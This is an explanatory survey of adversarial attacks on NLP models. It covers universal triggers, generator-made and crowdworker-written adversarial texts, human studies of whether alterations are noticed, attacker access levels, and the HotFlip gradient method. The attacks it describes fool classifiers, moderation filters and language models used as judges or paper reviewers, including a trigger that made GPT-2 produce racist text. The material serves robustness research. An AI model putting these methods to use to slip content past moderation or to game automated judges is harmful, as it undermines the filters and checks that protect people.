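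A passage with one stray sentence may still deserve a high score, so these figures don't show how often the models were wrong. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses a better test, counting an insertion as successful if it raises a relevant passage's score at all. An unrelated sentence cannot make the passage more relevant, so any rise is an error. Before any training against such attacks, insertions raised the score in 31.2% of cases for a retriever, 21.1% for a reranker and only 2.33% for a reward model, which scores answers while a chatbot is being trained.

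Both studies come from the same research group. The second used models of at most three billion parameters for these tests, so neither study shows how the strongest judges of 2026 would behave. The inserted sentences contained no commands, so these results do not cover prompt injection.

### One phrase for many inputs

Jia and Liang's method builds a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a short sequence of tokens that works on any input. They call it a universal trigger. For a target label ỹ, the best trigger is

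t_adv = argmin over t′ of E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, F(t′; t)) ]

where *T* is the collection of inputs, *F* is the model, (t′; t) is the input *t* with the candidate trigger *t*′ in front, and *L* is the loss, which is low when the model predicts ỹ. The average over *T* makes the trigger universal. The search begins with a dummy trigger, such as "the the the", and uses gradients to pick replacement tokens that lower the average loss over a batch of inputs.

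Finding a trigger this way requires white-box access to some model, but once someone publishes the trigger, anyone can paste it into a text without access to any model. The search-and-replace rules of Ribeiro and colleagues are also reusable, but each applies only to sentences that contain the phrase it replaces.

In one test, researchers searched for triggers that would make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative, excluding words that express sentiment. One word cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 46%, three words cut it to 29%, and ten words cut it to 13%, so an attacker has to choose between a shorter trigger and a more effective one.

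The results on natural language inference were more extreme. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding a single negative word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. This happened with all three models tested, including one not used in the search. An unrelated word about sport lowered accuracy almost as much, so the change in meaning can't fully explain the drop, although a negative word can turn a statement into a denial and make "contradiction" the right label.

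The training data explain much of this result. Some words occur far more often in contradictory sentences than in others, and the models had learned to treat those words as evidence of contradiction. Wallace and colleagues picked three such words from the data's statistics, without using gradients, so anyone with the dataset could have found them. Each word cut one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to below 4%.

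Triggers can also make a reading-comprehension model return an answer the attacker has chosen. When a paragraph included a trigger containing a false answer, the model returned exactly that answer to 44–48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Swapping in a different false answer worked about as well. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the attack succeeded every time, which suggests that the model was selecting any name, date or place in a familiar context.

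The researchers found six tokens that led GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. One of the tokens named an ethnic group, but that token alone led to such statements in only 2% of samples. With a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, the same six tokens led to such statements in 58% of samples.

Most multi-word triggers look like nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the search, which updates each token separately, and cites later work that generates the whole phrase together. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that people can easily detect meaningless sequences.

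A conspicuous trigger still counts as an attack, because the text needs to look unaltered only if someone will read it in time to act. A reader who sees three stray words before a complaint will still recognise a complaint, so the altered text is valid. If a program sorts the complaints before anyone reads them, the damage is done by the time someone notices the words. Software can sometimes detect nonsense by measuring how improbable the words are, but Tamber and Lin note that attackers can easily get past such filters by choosing words more carefully.

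### Texts decoded from a generator

An attacker can avoid nonsense by having a generator write the whole text. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) does this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce realistic data while a second network, the critic, learns to tell the generator's output from real data. The word "adversarial" in the network's name refers to this contest, not to an attack.

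The trained generator *G* turns a list of 100 numbers, *z*, into a sentence. Each list is a point in a continuous space where nearby points tend to produce similar sentences. A separate network, the inverter *I*, works in the opposite direction and finds a point for a given sentence *x*. The adversarial example is

x* = G(z*), where z* is the point *z* nearest to I(x) for which F(G(z)) ≠ F(x).

The attack encodes the original sentence as a point in a continuous space and samples other points close to it. It decodes each point into a sentence and submits it to the target model, widening the sampling area until at least one sentence changes the prediction. Of the sentences that do, it keeps the one whose point is closest to the original. The attack needs only the model's final decisions, and working with points lets it make slight changes that can't be made directly to text.

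Small moves between points can still change the wording a lot. In a test of the method on inference, the first sentence was about a man grilling and the second was "The man is walking his dog". Against the most accurate of three classifiers, the attack changed the second sentence to "A man is winning a race". Both versions contradict the first sentence, so the correct label stays the same even though the meaning has changed.

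The researchers also asked people about sentences generated for 20 pairs, with four responses to each question.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance moved | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62% | 0.12 | – | – |
| Recurrent network | 70% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| Tree-structured network | 89% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

The attack had to move further to fool more accurate classifiers, and the results resembled the original less. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method implicitly assumes a small enough move leaves the text in the same class. This assumption is least safe against the best classifier, where the moves are largest. They asked people about the sentences' grammar and similarity to the original but not about the correct label, so the study does not show how many of the sentences were valid.

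*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that needs no original sentence. It takes a random point and a requested class, such as "negative", and produces a text. The researchers train the generator against a fixed target classifier, while a separate network for each class learns to distinguish generated texts from real ones in that class. Once trained, the generator can produce an unlimited number of texts.

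### Texts that people write to defeat a model

People can write adversarial examples too. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), question writers see a model's predictions and explanations, then edit their questions until the model answers them wrongly but people can still answer them. Building an interface for writers is often easier than training a generator, and the writers' tactics can suggest automatic attacks.

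In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this approach on a large scale to natural language inference. Each crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a sentence to fit the label, and then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the correct label, the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. The researchers collected about 163,000 training examples over three rounds, using a stronger model in each.

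One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A writer added the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the passage, but the model labelled it as neither implied nor contradicted. The writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain. A generator that searches near an existing sentence works without such a hypothesis about why a model will fail.

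In the first round, writers took an average of 199 seconds to find an example that other people confirmed, and in the second they took 355. The examples they found also depended on the model they faced. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) finds signs that the first model was weak on numbers, which would lead writers to produce many examples about numbers. In the second and third rounds, the researchers drew a model at random from a group for each attempt. These models still scored only about 20% on those rounds' test examples, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the writers must have found weaknesses that the whole group shared.

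A language model can replace the human writer, as in the attacks on fact-checkers and on the classifier of truthful and deceptive accounts. But those models rewrote existing texts, so the results may not carry over to texts written from scratch.

### Who decides the right label?

When a text has no original, "preserved meaning" can only mean that the text fits its intended label. But that label may be wrong. For example, a generator asked for a negative review may write a positive one, and a classifier that correctly labels it positive will then appear to fail.

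Human writers make the same kind of error. Nie and colleagues had two other people check every example that seemed to fool the model, and a third if those two disagreed. The model's error rate was 18.5% by the writers' labels but 9.5% when the researchers counted only errors that at least two people had confirmed, so about half of the apparent errors were doubtful. Checkers did not always agree even on confirmed labels. One writer claimed that a passage contradicted the statement that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. Two checkers agreed, but a third thought the passage left the matter open.

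People confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in the first round and 49% in the second and third. As with paraphrases, wrong labels probably account for a larger share of the apparent failures when the model is better. Writers may also have produced more doubtful examples as the task became harder.

Labelling errors can also hide a model's real failures. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports on three trained annotators who wrote questions on Dynabench, a platform that automatically checks whether a model has been fooled. The platform counted some questions as fooling the model when the annotators judged that they had not, and it missed others that had. The study was too small to show how common either error is.

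A new text also has no original that the model handled correctly, so ordinary text might have made the model fail just as often. In the second round of the inference experiment, people confirmed errors on 8.1% of the sentences written to fool the model. A model with the same training got 7–9% of ordinary test questions wrong. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but the writers' advantage may have been largely that they could keep trying.

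Some tasks allow researchers to check for errors without an original text or an overall label. Zhao and colleagues looked for English sentences with two verbs for which Google Translate, in October 2017, produced a German translation with only one. They started from a sentence about people eating in a dim restaurant and found one about people eating in a living room, for which the translation left out the eating. The change of room does not matter because the check compares the new sentence with its own translation, but the check can detect only missing verbs.

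For most other tasks, a person has to read the text and decide. A language model could do this more cheaply, but GPT-4o gave perfect scores to passages with stray sentences, which shows that a model used as a judge can be misled by the kind of text it is supposed to check.

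## Do readers notice the changes, and does the meaning survive?

Most of the success rates reported so far come from automatic tests. Even if a text passes these tests, a person might reject it because it means something different from the original, deserves a different label, looks altered or contains bad grammar. Papers on these attacks often don't distinguish these four problems, although a text can have one without another. The invented versions of "The service was terrible and we will not return" below illustrate this.

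| Altered text | Property it has | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The service were terrible and we will not return | Semantic preservation: the complaint is the same | Grammaticality: "were" should be "was" |
| The soup was cold and we will not return | Validity: the review is still negative | Semantic preservation: the complaint is different |
| The service was excellent and we will return | Low perceptibility: nothing looks altered | Validity: the review is now positive |
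| The servicing was terrible and we will not return | Grammaticality: the sentence breaks no rule | Low perceptibility: "servicing" looks odd |

Real attacks produce the same mixtures. Morris and colleagues collected examples from TextFooler, which changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is grammatical, but few people would write it. In another review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is also grammatical but means something quite different.

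Whether readers notice a change also depends on whether they have the original. A reader comparing the two versions can spot even a perfect synonym, while one who sees only the altered text can judge only whether it looks odd. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text must look like the original, from semantic imperceptibility, where it must mean the same. "Imperceptibility" is a loose term for the second, since a reader can notice that "terrible" has become "dreadful" and still agree that the meaning is unchanged.

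### What readers thought of two synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues asked people to judge the output of TextFooler, which replaces the most influential words first, and of the genetic attack, which combines promising altered texts over several generations. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the model and had ten crowdworkers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

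The researchers proposed counting a text as preserving the meaning if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, so both fell short. On the long film reviews that both attacks altered, TextFooler averaged 3.41. The researchers suspect that TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack because it checks sentence similarity, which the genetic attack does not.

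People tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. Synonym attacks leave most words unchanged, so the results of earlier studies, which often asked about similarity, may be too favourable. The new question did not produce close agreement either. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a text.

In a separate test, workers read a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews, averaging about 20 words, and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, so the other 43% passed as real, and they wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals as altered.

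LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of the texts TextFooler changed and 32% of those the genetic attack changed. Some were errors that people seldom make. Phrases with the wrong verb form, such as "can't compares", occurred 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered versions.

### A stricter version of TextFooler

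To find out how often an attack could succeed with texts that readers accept, Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted. It searches in the same way as TextFooler but requires

cos(w, w′) ≥ 0.9 and cos(s(x), s(x′)) ≥ 0.98

where *w* and *w*′ are the vectors of the original word and its replacement, and s(x) and s(x′) are the vectors of the whole original and altered texts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. TextFooler had accepted words with a similarity as low as 0.5. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that makes LanguageTool report a new error.

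The researchers chose both thresholds from people's answers. They first asked workers whether swapping the words in a pair generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the word threshold at 0.9. Keeping that threshold fixed, they generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the original survey on 100 texts from each. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the meaning survived.

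The stricter attack rarely succeeded. All the classifiers in the table were versions of BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
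| Inference (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The Yelp texts still fell just short of the proposed rating of 4. On the short film reviews, workers told altered texts from originals with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%, so the changes were harder to notice but still detectable.

The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success the most. Dropping only that limit raised success on the long film reviews from 13.9% to 87.1%. Dropping only the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0%, and dropping only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. Few words probably have a substitute with a similarity of at least 0.9, so the search has few substitutes to try.

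In a random sample of ten short film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on nine, while TFAdjusted, which has stricter limits, succeeded on only one. In one review, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. A reader might well find the changed review negative too. TFAdjusted's one success came from changing "clever bits" to "clever traits" in a lukewarm review.

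Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion applies to attacks that rely on these automatic checks. A similarity threshold also rejects some replacements that a person would accept, so an attacker who reads the candidates could succeed more often than TFAdjusted did.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) argues the opposite, that the limits in common use are too strict, because comparing search methods is uninformative if the limits leave little to search. Loosening the limits makes sense for that purpose, but not for measuring how often an attack would get past a reader, because looser limits let in texts like the "terribly jointed" review.

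### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The papers that introduced these attacks rarely tested them on many people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that TextFooler's human evaluation had two participants, BERT-Attack's and BAE's had three each, and CLARE's had five. Its own survey covered 378 adults, about half recruited through a crowdsourcing site and the rest through universities and social networks. The texts came from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers, run with their default settings on film and Yelp reviews.

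Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. For each text, they chose a positive or negative label, rated how clear the meaning was and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had been changed in each, and tried to pick out those words. Finally, they compared the same four texts with their originals.

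Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the right label, compared with 88.78% of the originals. The alterations account for only the difference of about 17 percentage points, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the original reviews. They suspected that 60.33% of the altered texts had been changed, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

Between about 12% and 39.67% of the altered texts must have been both valid and unsuspected. The upper limit is the share that escaped suspicion. The lower limit follows because that share and the valid share add up to about 112%, so at least 12% of the texts must belong to both groups.

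| Attack | Given the right label | Suspected | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA (faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov (greedy synonym attack) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
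| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

BAE and CLARE use masked language models, which can suggest words with the opposite meaning. Readers suspected their texts less often than most, but labelled them correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the attacks counted as successes had changed the reader's answer as well as the classifier's. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals but suspected 61.5% of them, close to the 57% that workers had recognised in the earlier study.

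The comparison favours FGA and IGA in one respect, because they never change more than 20% of the words, while the researchers selected texts evenly across different amounts of change up to 40%. Texts with more changes aroused more suspicion and were less clear, so part of FGA's low suspicion rate may come from its lighter edits. The even selection may also have made heavily altered texts more common in the survey than in the attacks' normal output. The amount of change had no measurable effect on validity, so lighter editing does not explain why FGA and IGA kept the right label so often.

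Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated as not clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated as very clear. In texts they suspected, they identified 45% of the altered words. When they knew how many words to look for, they identified 52%.

All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words, and sentiment was the only task. People might react differently to longer texts, more formal writing or another language. The participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, and half the texts in the first part were altered. Someone browsing restaurant reviews gets no such warning and would probably suspect fewer of them.

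### Misspellings and rewritten sentences

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks because readers notice misspellings easily and spelling software can often reverse them. However, the TextBugger study found that most readers can still recognise the words. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) explains that people rely on their senses when they read, so they can recognise an altered word from its appearance or sound.

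*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares character-level and word-level attacks on material that a real attacker might want to get past a filter. Annotators judged whether texts from successful attacks still conveyed the attacker's message. A score of 2 means that all the sampled texts did. The disinformation category is made up of fake or unverified product reviews.

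| Attack | Unit changed | Disinformation | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | Character | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, heavier setting | Character | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| TextFooler | Word | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | Word | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | Word | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Misspelled texts kept their message better than texts with substituted words, even at the heavier setting. The difference was smaller for toxic comments, perhaps because the offence often lies in one or two words and is lost when an attack makes them unrecognisable. The researchers' own simple method, designed to imitate the crude edits of ordinary users, scored 1.78 and 1.98. BERT-Attack did far worse here than in the survey of sentiment labels, where readers gave 71.1% of its texts the right label. Keeping a sentiment label is an easier test than delivering a particular message, because a review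 can stay negative after losing most of its content.

People checked the rewritten sentences in the studies of SCPN and of style rewrites, and the results were mixed. The studies did not test whether readers would notice the rewriting in a long document.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice the changes, as part of a study of language models that review scientific papers. An author might alter a paper to get a better review from such a model. The researchers altered papers with five attacks and recruited 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. The students first saw two papers and had to say which one an attack had altered, or that they could not tell. They then saw a single altered paper, were told the kind of attack and had to find the altered paragraph.

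| Attack | Change | Chose the altered paper | Could not tell | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Stray punctuation | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Word substitutions | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Word substitutions | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| Style attack | Biblical style | 73% | 24% | 21% |

The first two columns of figures add up to more than 100% for some attacks, so the accuracy must leave out students who could not tell. If each student judged one pair per attack, fewer than ten gave a definite answer for BERT-Attack, which makes its 50% accuracy very uncertain. The share who could not tell, 72%, is more informative.

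Students found it hard to notice a misspelling when they compared two long papers without knowing what to look for. Once they knew that the paper contained spelling changes, almost all who answered found the right paragraph. Substituted words were still hard to find even with that help. Students could often tell from the biblical style which paper was altered, but they seldom found the altered passage without a clean copy to compare.

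The attacks raised the models' total score by at least one point for 71% to 92% of the papers in one collection. A one-point increase is easy to reach, because the total combines eight scores of up to ten points each and an attacker could try dozens of versions and keep the best. Some of the increases may be due to chance variation between reviews.

### Why automatic checks disagree with readers

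Lin and colleagues also measured how well the altered sentences kept their meaning, using BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the tokens in two texts. BERT-Attack's sentences averaged 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and the style attack's averaged 0.86. They conclude that word substitution largely preserves meaning, but in their own example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which is the opposite. Their example of the style attack adds a few words and means nearly the same as the original.

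Scores of this kind depend heavily on shared words, so replacing one word in a long sentence with its opposite may barely lower them. A paraphrase changes many words and may score lower, even if a reader would say it keeps the meaning.

The sentence encoders that attacks use to check whether meaning is preserved are imperfect even on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues cite a standard benchmark on which similarity scores from TextFooler's encoder had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version of BERT trained to rate similarity reached 0.865.

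An attack makes such errors matter more because it keeps searching until a text passes. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 2% of the candidates that change the meaning. Among 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

if the errors are independent. As with the worst of 15 persuasive rewrites, the search also tends to select exactly the texts that the check should have stopped. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, regard adversarial examples in general as an instance of it. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* applies the idea to the checks themselves, and evaluates them by running attacks against them directly.

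Grammar checkers miss errors because they find only what their rules describe. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants who compared altered texts with the originals saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. TFAdjusted's texts contain no new errors according to LanguageTool, but TFAdjusted used LanguageTool to select them, so this does not show what readers would find.

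In the survey, people were reportedly less likely to suspect texts with grammatical errors than texts without them, but this result may be backwards. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as reporting an error, people were actually more likely to suspect texts with errors, which would be less surprising.

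Fluency scores can mislead too. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so lower values should indicate more natural writing. Chen and colleagues found that their crude, heavily edited texts had lower perplexity than the output of other attacks, despite containing more grammatical errors. They suspect that the language model had been trained on so much informal online writing that it assigned such texts a high probability.

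Researchers keep using automatic checks because, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, asking people is slow and expensive. A search may consider hundreds of candidates, too many to show each one to a reader, but people can check a sample of the finished texts, as these studies did. People's judgements also vary. In the 2023 survey, participants with professional English recognised altered texts 64.6% of the time, while the groups with limited and native English scored 54.8% and 57.0%.

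### Must an attack go unnoticed?

Many papers assume that the text's meaning must survive the changes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* says that attacks must be imperceptible, meaning that people should not easily notice the alteration. Zhang and colleagues argued in their 2019 survey that practical attacks should be unnoticeable and also keep the grammar and meaning intact, since both readers and grammar software can catch invalid words. They made an exception for researchers who use the altered texts only to strengthen a model.

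Chen and colleagues reject this assumption for attacks on security. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and wants the target to understand the message, but doesn't mind if the target notices strange spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the message and limiting the resources the attack needs above making few changes or writing well. They would demand small changes mainly when the altered texts will be used as training data, because a developer wants high-quality examples. This is nearly the reverse of the exception made in the 2019 survey.

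They acknowledge limits to their argument. Spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally, so quality still matters there. Crude editing also did not defeat every filter. In their tests, which gave the attacks only the filter's final decision, their method succeeded on 72.4% of the texts in one hate-speech dataset, but no method succeeded on more than 6.5% of the emails in either of two spam datasets.

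In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned the assumption that an adversarial example must resemble an original input, mainly with examples from images and video. They define an adversarial example by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake. The limits on what the attacker may submit depend on the situation, and they describe five kinds.

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Their example |
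|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found convincing |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that must fool a face scanner while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular kind of content | Spam email |
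| No limit | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone protected by face recognition |

How visible the changes can be depends on who sees the input. Viewers of the illegal stream, like readers of a pirated book, will put up with visible changes. The guards work against the attacker, so the disguise has to look real. In a third example, someone posts a compromising picture to harass the person it shows. The people who see it neither help nor resist the attacker, so the picture only has to remain recognisable.

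Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. A less noticeable change can still let the attacker deny responsibility more easily or use the method for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make the change invisible can usually make a visible one or start from a different input. Whether people notice a change also depends on how much time they have and whether they are looking for it, as the students who searched for misspellings later showed.

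Dyrmishi and colleagues take the other side for text that people read, arguing that malicious writing is ultimately aimed at human readers, who may distrust a phishing email with awkward vocabulary or a news story full of names that do not exist. Their argument is weaker for hate speech, another of their examples, because an insult can hurt even when it is obviously altered. An insult that readers no longer recognize as one has failed, so both sides require the message to survive. Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat, so there is less disagreement between the two papers than their conclusions suggest.

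The argument that changes need not be hidden from readers is strongest where software checks the text before it reaches a sympathetic or unwilling reader. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found that automated moderation can miss harmful text that is plain to human readers.

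## What does the attacker need to know about the model?

An attacker who knows which changes readers will accept still has to find one that makes the model fail. How they search depends on how much of the model they can see, which ranges from every parameter to nothing.

| Access | What the attacker sees | How the attacker can search | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters | Compute gradients and rank every possible edit | Models anyone can download; developers testing their own |
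| Grey-box | Part of the picture, such as the model's design | Build a similar model and attack that | Companies that adapt a well-known public model |
| Score-based | The probability of each label, for any text submitted | Change one word at a time and watch the score | Online services that report their confidence |
| Hard-label | Only the final label, for any text submitted | Find any altered text that fools the model, then repair it | Services and filters that hide their scores |
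| Transfer without queries | Another model, but nothing of the target | Attack the other model and reuse the result | Targets that block or limit repeated queries |
| Blind noise | Nothing | No search | Anyone who can send a message |

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attackers by three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, design and settings. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the design but not the parameters, or of the parameters but not the training data.

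By that definition, someone who downloads an open model without its training data is a grey-box attacker. Papers on text attacks usually call this white-box access, as the table does, because the parameters are enough to compute gradients. "Black-box" is also ambiguous, since it covers both attackers who see scores and attackers who see only labels.

NIST treats what an attacker can do separately from what they know. For predictive systems, it lists six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test inputs, control of the source code, query access, and a limit on the attacker's control over training labels. For example, a person can know every parameter of an open spam filter but be unable to change the copy that a company runs. Someone who plants text on websites may influence a model they know nothing about.

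### Ranking every edit with one gradient

With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of every possible character substitution at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do this using the one-hot encoding of the text. Replacing the character *a* at position *i* with *b* adds a vector *v* to the input, with −1 in the place for *a*, +1 in the place for *b* and zeros everywhere else. For a small change *v*, the loss *L* is approximately

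L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · v

Only two entries of *v* are not zero, so the estimated change in the loss is

L(x + v) − L(x) ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

The attacker gets all these derivatives, even for characters that the text does not contain, by running the model on the text once (a forward pass) and computing the gradient once (a backward pass). To estimate the effect of a substitution, the attacker subtracts the current character's derivative from the replacement's. "The service was terrible and we will not return" has 39 letters, which allows 39 × 25 = 975 substitutions. The attacker can rank all of them from one backward pass, whereas an attacker without gradients would need 975 queries to test them. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, HotFlip uses the gradient only to choose between real edits.

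An invented classifier shows how the estimate can go wrong. It computes a score *s* for "negative", converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and has the loss L = −ln p. The "l" in "terrible" adds 2 to the score and the rest of the review adds 1, so s = 3 and p = 95.3%. An "i" in place of the "l" would add 1, and a "k" would subtract 0.5. A "g" would subtract max(0, 5x_g − 1), where x_g is the entry for "g" in the one-hot vector. Many neural networks contain thresholds like this.

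Each derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) times the derivative of the score, and 1 − p is 0.047. This gives −0.095 for "l" and 0.024 for "k", so the estimate for replacing "l" with "k" is 0.024 − (−0.095) = 0.119.

| New letter | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss | Probability of "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.05 | 0.08 | 88% |
| k | 0.12 | 0.43 | 62% |
| g | 0.09 | 3.00 | 5% |

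The estimate ranks "k" first, but only "g" changes the label. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original text, while a substitution changes two entries by a whole unit. All three estimates are too low because the loss gets steeper as the classifier becomes less confident. The error is largest for "g" because its threshold lies between 0 and 1, so the slope at 0 does not include the effect of crossing it. An attacker can reduce such errors by running the model on the few highest-ranked candidates instead of relying on the top one.

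To make several edits, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and uses beam search to keep the most promising sequences of edits. With a beam of width *b* and *r* edits, it needs about *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes. Four edits to the restaurant review with a beam of ten take about 40 of each, while testing every substitution at every step would take about 39,000 queries. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, because the later letters of the word shift by one place.

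Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-based classifier of news articles by changing at most 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. An attacker who could only submit random character changes did much worse.

The same method works on words, but it was far less successful when the researchers left stop words unchanged and required each substitute to have a similar word vector and the same part of speech as the original. Under these limits, one or two substitutions produced only 41 adversarial examples against a sentiment classifier, 2% of the texts it had labelled correctly. Full access to a model does not help much when there are few acceptable substitutes.

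### Searching with scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores but not its gradients can rank words by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the scores change, as TextFooler does. This measures the effect of each deletion directly, while a gradient would only estimate it. But it takes one query per word, and the attacker needs further queries to find out which replacement words will work.

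Morris and colleagues measured how much work two search methods take by running both on 1,000 short film reviews against the same BERT classifier. They used TextFooler's limits on word replacement and TFAdjusted's stricter ones.

| Search | Limits | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | TextFooler | 77.0 | 91.1% |
| Genetic | TextFooler | 3,225.7 | 95.0% |
| Greedy | TFAdjusted | 27.1 | 10.6% |
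| Genetic | TFAdjusted | 4,431.6 | 12.0% |

Under TextFooler's limits, the genetic search used 42 times as many queries to raise the success rate by about four percentage points. That may suit a researcher who runs the model on their own computer, but it would be a poor choice for someone who pays for each query or wants to avoid attention. The greedy search used fewer queries under the stricter limits, probably because it soon ran out of permitted words, while the genetic search kept trying new combinations.

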